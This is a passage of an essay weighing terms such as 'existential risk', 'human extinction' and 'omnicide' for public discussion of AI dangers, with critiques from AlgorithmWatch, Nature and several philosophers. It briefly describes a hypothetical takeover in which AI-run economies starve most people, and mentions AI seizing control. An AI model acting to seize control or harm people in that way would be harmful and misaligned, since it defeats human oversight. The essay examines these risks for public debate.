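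However, nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction the way other researchers can check a regression. Listeners have to rely partly on the judgement of whoever gives the figure, so it is reasonable to ask what that person believes and who pays them. That is a reason to examine the estimate carefully, but replacing "existential" with another word would not make it more trustworthy.

### Whether the warning helps AI companies

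AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, takes long-term risks from AI seriously but objects to how longtermists reason about them. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), describes an "illusion of neutrality". A focus on extinction looks impartial because almost everyone opposes extinction. But multiplying even a small probability of extinction by a vast number of future people gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive today. The calculation also leaves out rights and dignity altogether, because nobody can put a number on them.

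The size of the effect depends on whom one counts. Cremer and Kemp cite 10¹⁶ as a low estimate of how many people could live in the future. With a 1% chance of extinction, the expected losses are:

Counting future people: 0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁴ lives

Counting only people alive today: 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives

The first figure is 12,500 times the world's current population, so large that no other problem could outweigh it. The second is still very large, but people can weigh it against poverty, war or disease. A speaker can therefore warn of extinction without using the arithmetic that AlgorithmWatch objects to.

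Loi and colleagues also think the longtermist view suits AI companies. If AI remains controllable, the companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, profits will no longer matter. A company can also point to its safety research as proof of responsibility and avoid questions about the harm it does now. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists other possible benefits. Talk of existential risk makes a company's products sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff, and it may lead to regulations that large companies can afford and small rivals can't. Academics and charities who repeat the warning may therefore help the companies without meaning to.

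The companies benefit from the warning only as long as nobody acts on it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement, argued that if the executives who signed it believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. A government that believed them might decide to make them do so.

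Plainer words don't remove suspicions of marketing either. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or a calculated attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before it was due to go public. The phrase "kill all humans" isn't any movement's jargon, and people were suspicious because of where Hubinger worked.

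Someone outside the industry who worries that their warnings will promote AI companies can add a demand that the companies would dislike. For example, "AI could kill everyone, so regulators should be able to stop a company from training a new model" would do little to promote that company, with or without the word "existential".

### Whether it takes attention from other harms

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" but serious discussion of "actual risks" is. The editors also compared warnings about existential risks to a magician's sleight of hand.

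The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues make a more moderate version of the argument in *AI and the falling sky* (2024). They think existential risk, which they call "X-Risk", makes such good headlines that it crowds out discussion of the harm AI already does, dangers unrelated to AI (such as drug-resistant microbes), and the very large benefits AI might bring. They also see a conflict of interest when technology companies lead the public debate about the ethics of their own products. They want people to keep discussing existential risk, but alongside these other subjects, and to compare the large risks with one another.

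Bareis and colleagues would go further and shift attention from the worst possible outcome to how society uses AI. They argue that any future with AI, good or bad, will have to develop from those uses.

Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to *Nature* with a principle from risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this principle when they examine many people who turn out to be well, because missing one heart attack would do so much harm. Criminal courts treat a false alarm as the worse mistake, so they let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the side whose mistake would do more damage has to meet a higher standard of proof. Price thinks that people who dismiss extinction from AI have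 to meet that higher standard, and that the editors of *Nature* fell far short of it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in the booster rockets, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while engineers at the agency put the real chance at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is:

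3 / (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million flights

Price rounds this to 1 in 10 million and treats it as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone.

The obvious objection is that such a principle could forbid almost anything. A 1 in 100 chance of losing seven people amounts to 0.07 expected deaths. With eight billion people at stake, a chance of about 1 in 114 billion gives the same number, and nobody could rule out every danger to that standard. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", because a stranger could demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster. Price replies that the problem doesn't arise here, since the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%.

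Loi and colleagues would answer that these figures are only opinions about something that has never happened, and that percentages make them look more scientific than they are. Price accepts that they are rough but points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. People who have to decide must use the best judgements available. The comparison is imperfect, as Price admits, because those engineers knew the actual rocket, whereas AI researchers are judging systems that nobody has built yet.

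Price's argument is more convincing than that of *Nature*'s editors, who wanted people to stop talking about a danger that many leading scientists take seriously. But his principle doesn't show how much attention the danger deserves compared with biased software or fraud, and Price himself wants people to work on both, which puts him close to Jecker and colleagues. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found only weak signs of distraction in individual readers, so the two positions may also be easier to combine than *Nature*'s editors feared.

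The argument about attention also has little to do with vocabulary, because an editor who thinks newspapers print too much about extinction will still object if they call it a "catastrophe".

### A sign of membership

A listener may take "existential risk" as a sign that the speaker belongs to the AI safety camp, and stop listening. This would matter to anyone who needs allies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that when the public doesn't care much about an issue, elites and institutions decide the policy, and that in the United States this now favours the technology industry. A campaign for stricter rules may therefore need the support of trade unions, churches and civil rights groups that have no connection with effective altruism.

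Bristow and colleagues think the division into two camps is largely a caricature, but one that still affects whether people trust each other. They find problems with almost every word in the dispute. "Near-term" can sound like an accusation of short-sightedness, and "long-term" like self-praise. "Ethics" is misleading as the name of one side, because the other side's concern for future generations is also ethical. If "safety" refers only to extinction, a man arrested because of faulty face recognition has no safety problem. "Alignment" can make discrimination sound like a minor technical fault.

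According to Bristow and colleagues, AI safety researchers use "existential risk" to mean human extinction, while AI ethics researchers also apply "existential" to dangers that could destroy a particular person or community. If a government's algorithm wrongly cut off disability benefits for someone who couldn't live without them, an ethics researcher might call that an existential risk for the claimant. A safety researcher might think this was an exaggeration, and the ethics researcher might think the safety researcher didn't care whether the claimant lived.

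The dispute is heated enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals. They recommend that people act as "surprising validators", who say openly when they agree with the other side. Some AI ethics researchers would find it easier to cooperate if safety researchers admitted that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers can admit this and still warn about the risk.

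Bristow and colleagues also use the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a general concept and a particular conception of it. Almost everyone supports the concept of justice, but people hold different conceptions of what it requires. Similarly, someone can support the concept of AI safety but reject the conception in which safe AGI leads humanity to the stars. They can therefore borrow a word such as "safety" and mean something different by it.

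Insider terms can become signs of group membership, as has happened with "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in disaster. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an online post, complains that people now give a high figure to show they belong. The term also makes "doomers" look like a single group, which opponents can dismiss as soon as one member makes a bad argument. "Existential risk" is a weaker sign of membership because presidents and newspapers use it too.

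Nobody seems to have measured how strongly "existential risk" identifies a speaker with the movement. Researchers could show people the same article using either "existential risk" or "human extinction" and ask what sort of person wrote it. Most of the public would probably have no idea, while people who work on AI policy might guess at once. The term also becomes a weaker sign of membership when enough people outside the movement use it. Jecker and colleagues write about "X-Risk" throughout an article that criticises longtermism, and few readers would take them for longtermists.

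### Disagreements among people who accept the danger

People who think that AI could kill everyone also disagree about the vocabulary. In *Long-termism vs. existential risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that effective altruists should talk to non-philosophers about existential risk rather than longtermism. He reasoned that the message "you and everyone you know might die" doesn't depend on a theory about people in the year 30,000, and that it leads listeners to the most important question, whether the danger is real.

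Alexander used an example to show when longtermism would make a difference. Suppose a donor can either rescue one billion people from poverty for certain, or have a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people alive today:

Ending poverty: 1 billion × 0.1 = 100 million

Preventing the war: 10 billion × 0.01 = 100 million

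A longtermist would choose to prevent the war, because that would also save all later generations. Alexander thinks real choices are almost never that close, so the philosophy rarely changes what anyone should do.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias reached a similar conclusion in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* on Slow Boring. Suppose someone studying malaria nets discovered a new parasite that would probably wipe out humanity within decades. The researcher would need to convince people that the parasite existed, but those people wouldn't have to share the values that had led the researcher to study malaria. In Yglesias's view, people disagree about whether AI could soon cause extinction but agree that they should prevent it.

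The philosopher William MacAskill, who defended longtermism in a book, replied to Alexander that people should promote their goals and not only the means to them. If campaigners who care about animals tell people to eat less meat for their health, people may switch from beef to chicken, and farmers will kill more animals. Similarly, someone who cares only about people alive today might hear about AI, decide that a good chance of a very long and happy life is worth a small chance of extinction, and want companies to build it faster. Values can therefore matter even when people agree about the facts, a point that Brennan and Yglesias rather play down.

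MacAskill also doubted that anyone could tell by reasoning alone which phrase works best, since similar audiences can react quite differently. He suggested promoting both "existential risk" and "longtermism" to see which caught on. "Longtermism" performed poorly in later label tests by Rethink Priorities.

Alexander's argument for "existential risk" actually supports using the word "extinction", because the message that everyone might die uses only the phrase's colloquial meaning. The technical meaning also includes futures in which nobody dies early. Alexander was comparing the phrase with "longtermism", and it looks less attractive when compared with plainer words.

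Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wanted to keep "existential" but narrow its meaning. The blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes Critch's explanation of how "AI safety" became a euphemism. Around 2015 and 2016, "safety" became an acceptable subject in AI research, and people worried about extinction used the word because it was hard to discuss bad outcomes more directly. By 2020, Critch had heard several people say that self-driving cars were "not really AI safety", even though car crashes are a safety problem.

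Critch therefore preferred "existential safety" for the prevention of human extinction, and "societal-scale risks" for other very large harms. People mostly agree on what extinction is, but not on which futures would be as bad. They would disagree about whether humanity had died out if everyone replaced themselves with a digital copy of their own mind, but that case is unlikely to confuse people reading a newspaper article about AI.

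"Existential safety" is precise once someone has explained it, but people new to the term might guess that it refers to existentialist philosophy. The 2023 extinction statement brought "societal-scale risks" to a wide audience, but that phrase can cover anything from mass unemployment to nuclear war.

### Possible replacements

The main alternatives differ in what they cover and in how easily people can misunderstand them.

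| Term | What it covers | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of potential | Includes permanent tyranny | Few people know the full meaning |
| Extinction risk | The end of the human species | Needs no explanation | Leaves out disasters with survivors |
| Omnicide | The killing of all or almost all people | Includes near-extinction | Unfamiliar, and may sound deliberate |
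| Global catastrophic risk | Very large harm across the world | Did well in label tests | No agreed threshold |
| Societal-scale risk | Any very large harm to society | Avoids arguments about what is worse than extinction | Very vague |

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use "omnicide" for events that kill all or almost all humans. An event that killed 99.9% of the world's eight billion people would leave eight million survivors. This would be omnicide but not extinction, and it might not be an existential catastrophe either, since the survivors could recover. The paper's definition excludes a slow decline through infertility or falling birth rates, which could end in extinction without anyone being killed.

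"Omnicide" resembles "homicide" and "genocide", so listeners may expect a killer who means to kill. Critch and Tsimerman use it more broadly. They classify omnicides as unintentional or as intended by a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system. In their example of an unintentional omnicide, robots gradually take over the economy and politics, companies cover farmland with solar panels because machines need electricity rather than food, and most people starve. A speaker who called this "omnicide" in public would have to explain both the word and the lack of intent.

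Supporters of "omnicide" hope that it will be harder to water down than "existential risk", which people can apply to the future of a job or an industry. But one supporter imagined people talking about "the omnicide of artists" when they only meant that artists were losing work. "Extinction" can be watered down too, since people talk about the extinction of small shops. Adding "human" solves most of the problem, because few people would describe job losses as human extinction.

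"Catastrophe" is the easiest of these words to dilute, but it is the most accurate for someone who thinks that AI could seize control and leave many people alive. Some safety researchers dislike the emphasis on literally everyone dying because they think this outcome is possible. If they used "catastrophe" instead, they would have to give the scale of the disaster each time, because California's law uses "catastrophic risk" for an incident that injures just over 50 people.

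"Human extinction" is the most familiar of the precise terms, and organisations in the field have begun to recommend it. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people to avoid jargon and say "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" instead of "existential risk". "Human extinction" is the better substitute, because "worst-case outcomes" could also describe something minor, such as an embarrassing reply from a company's chatbot. The same guide recommends "keeping AIs under human control" over "AI alignment", and warns against frightening people without offering hope.

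By September 2026 the debate about extinction had reached the mainstream press, so more people had presumably seen "existential risk" than when Rethink Priorities ran its tests. That weakens the objection that the phrase is unfamiliar. The coverage doesn't help with accuracy, though, because most press reports use the phrase to mean extinction, and readers learn only that narrower meaning.

People outside the movement therefore have good reason to prefer "human extinction" when that is what they mean, because it is clearer. The arguments about ideology and companies are weaker, because they apply mostly to the claim and to whoever makes it, and would still apply if the speaker used another word. No one needs to avoid "existential risk" entirely. A researcher who means the whole category can use the phrase with a definition, and an official answering a question about existential risk would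 only cause confusion by avoiding it.

Word choice matters more when the audience is divided. A union leader who addresses both AI ethics and AI safety researchers could say that members are already losing their jobs to AI and that AI might one day kill everyone. Both groups would understand the speech, and neither could tell from the vocabulary which side the speaker was on.
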